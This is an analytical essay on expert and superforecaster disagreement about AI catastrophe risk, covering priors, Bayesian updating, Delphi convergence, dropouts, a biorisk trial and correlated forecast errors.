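Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the groups misunderstood each other. In the final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. The researchers call this evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, because people can repeat an argument without thinking hard about it, and the concerned group spent less than half as much time on the project as the other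 group.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that one argument was also missing from the sceptics' list. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while some of the concerned said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Two people who agree that five independent things each have an even chance of going wrong could still disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe. It is about 3% if all five must go wrong and about 97% if any one is enough.

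This difference may go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and saw much more capable AI as a similar threat to humans.

One reader of the post suggested that the concerned have to rely on theory because they are predicting a break with the past, so the burden of proof falls on them. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with strong forecasting records is a bad sign. It is also unclear whether the concerned trust such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, the disagreement hardly reflects a difference in general worldview.

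Even perfectly rational people can keep disagreeing if they start from different beliefs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with the same prior beliefs must reach the same estimate once their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge among them. But the paper also calls the assumption of identical priors problematic.

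If experts start with different priors, shared evidence may not bring them much closer. Suppose two people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and 25%, and both consider a new finding ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. They should move to about 1% and 77%, which widens the gap between them from 25 percentage points to 76. An equally strong reassuring finding would instead move them to about 0.01% and 3.2%, much closer in percentage points. The ratio between their odds is the same in every case.

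Discussion should bring people closer more when each knows something the other doesn't, so the lack of movement after eight weeks suggests that missing facts were not the main reason the participants disagreed. It doesn't show whether they had different priors or just didn't trust one another's reasoning.

### What repeated rounds can do

The repeated rounds of a Delphi study can clear up misunderstandings and spread facts that only some participants knew. But they create no new evidence about the future, and the answers can converge for reasons unrelated to evidence.

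Suppose five experts estimate a risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, then each moves halfway towards the median of 5% out of politeness or self-doubt. The new estimates are 3%, 3.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 22.5%. The range has halved and the mean has fallen from 11.6% to 8.3%, though nobody has learned anything about the risk. The most worried expert may have been wrong or may have known something important.

Dropouts can also make experts' views appear to converge if people with unusual views are more likely to leave. About a fifth of the experts in the 2025 Delphi study of AI risks did not complete all three rounds, so a change in its averages could come from persuasion, conformity or a different mix of people. To tell these apart, researchers would need to follow the same individuals and record why each one changed their answer.

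### After the laboratory trial

Unlike participants in the adversarial collaboration, biorisk forecasters had a measured result to consider, from a laboratory trial with novices. Their forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028 moved closer together after Parry and colleagues showed them that result. But the forecasters saw one another's predictions at the same time, so either or both could explain the change.

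The individual changes provide a rough test of which mattered more. If surprise at the result was the main cause, people who had predicted the trial well should have changed their outbreak forecasts less often. Of the 15 most accurate, six lowered their forecast, eight kept it and one raised it. Of the other 50, 20 lowered it, 22 kept it and eight raised it. The share who lowered their forecast was 40% in both groups, which fits poorly with surprise as the main cause. The test is weak because the groups are small and even the most accurate forecasters may have expected too much from AI.

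It is also hard to explain by the result alone why nine people raised their forecasts, since AI had helped less than most people expected. Some may have moved towards the group's forecasts, and others may have reacted to news about AI in the three months between the surveys. The range could also have narrowed because a few people made careless, extreme guesses in the first survey and gave more ordinary answers in the second.

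Seeing other people's answers is not always enough to produce agreement. Participants in the adversarial collaboration saw them for eight weeks and hardly changed their own. But those participants belonged to two opposing groups, and the biorisk forecasters did not. The biorisk forecasters were also predicting a single year in the near future, and the trial had tested one of the assumptions behind their forecasts. The first two differences could explain the contrast even if the trial's result had little effect.

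A better design would randomly divide forecasters into four groups and show one group the result, one the other forecasts, one both and one neither. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the result from the effect of the other forecasts, and the group that saw neither would let researchers measure how much answers change when people answer again. With 65 people, each group would have about 16, so the researchers would probably need a larger panel.

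### When agreement means accuracy

Agreement is a better sign of accuracy when people make their mistakes independently. Suppose 20 forecasters each have a typical error of 10 percentage points, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Typically, each answer will differ from the group's average by about 7 points, and that average will be wrong by about 7 points. If discussion raised the correlation to 0.9 without making anyone more accurate, the spread would fall to about 3 points and the group would look much more certain, but the typical error of its average would rise to about 9.5 points.

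Discussion can also correct individual mistakes, so a narrower range of forecasts may reflect better accuracy. Organisers can check whether it does by collecting private forecasts on questions that will soon have answers, before and after discussion, and seeing whether the errors shrink along with the spread.

Agreement between forecasters does not guarantee accuracy. The tournament's experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI progress, even though they disagreed about extinction. The median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, about five years before the earlier of the two forecasts.
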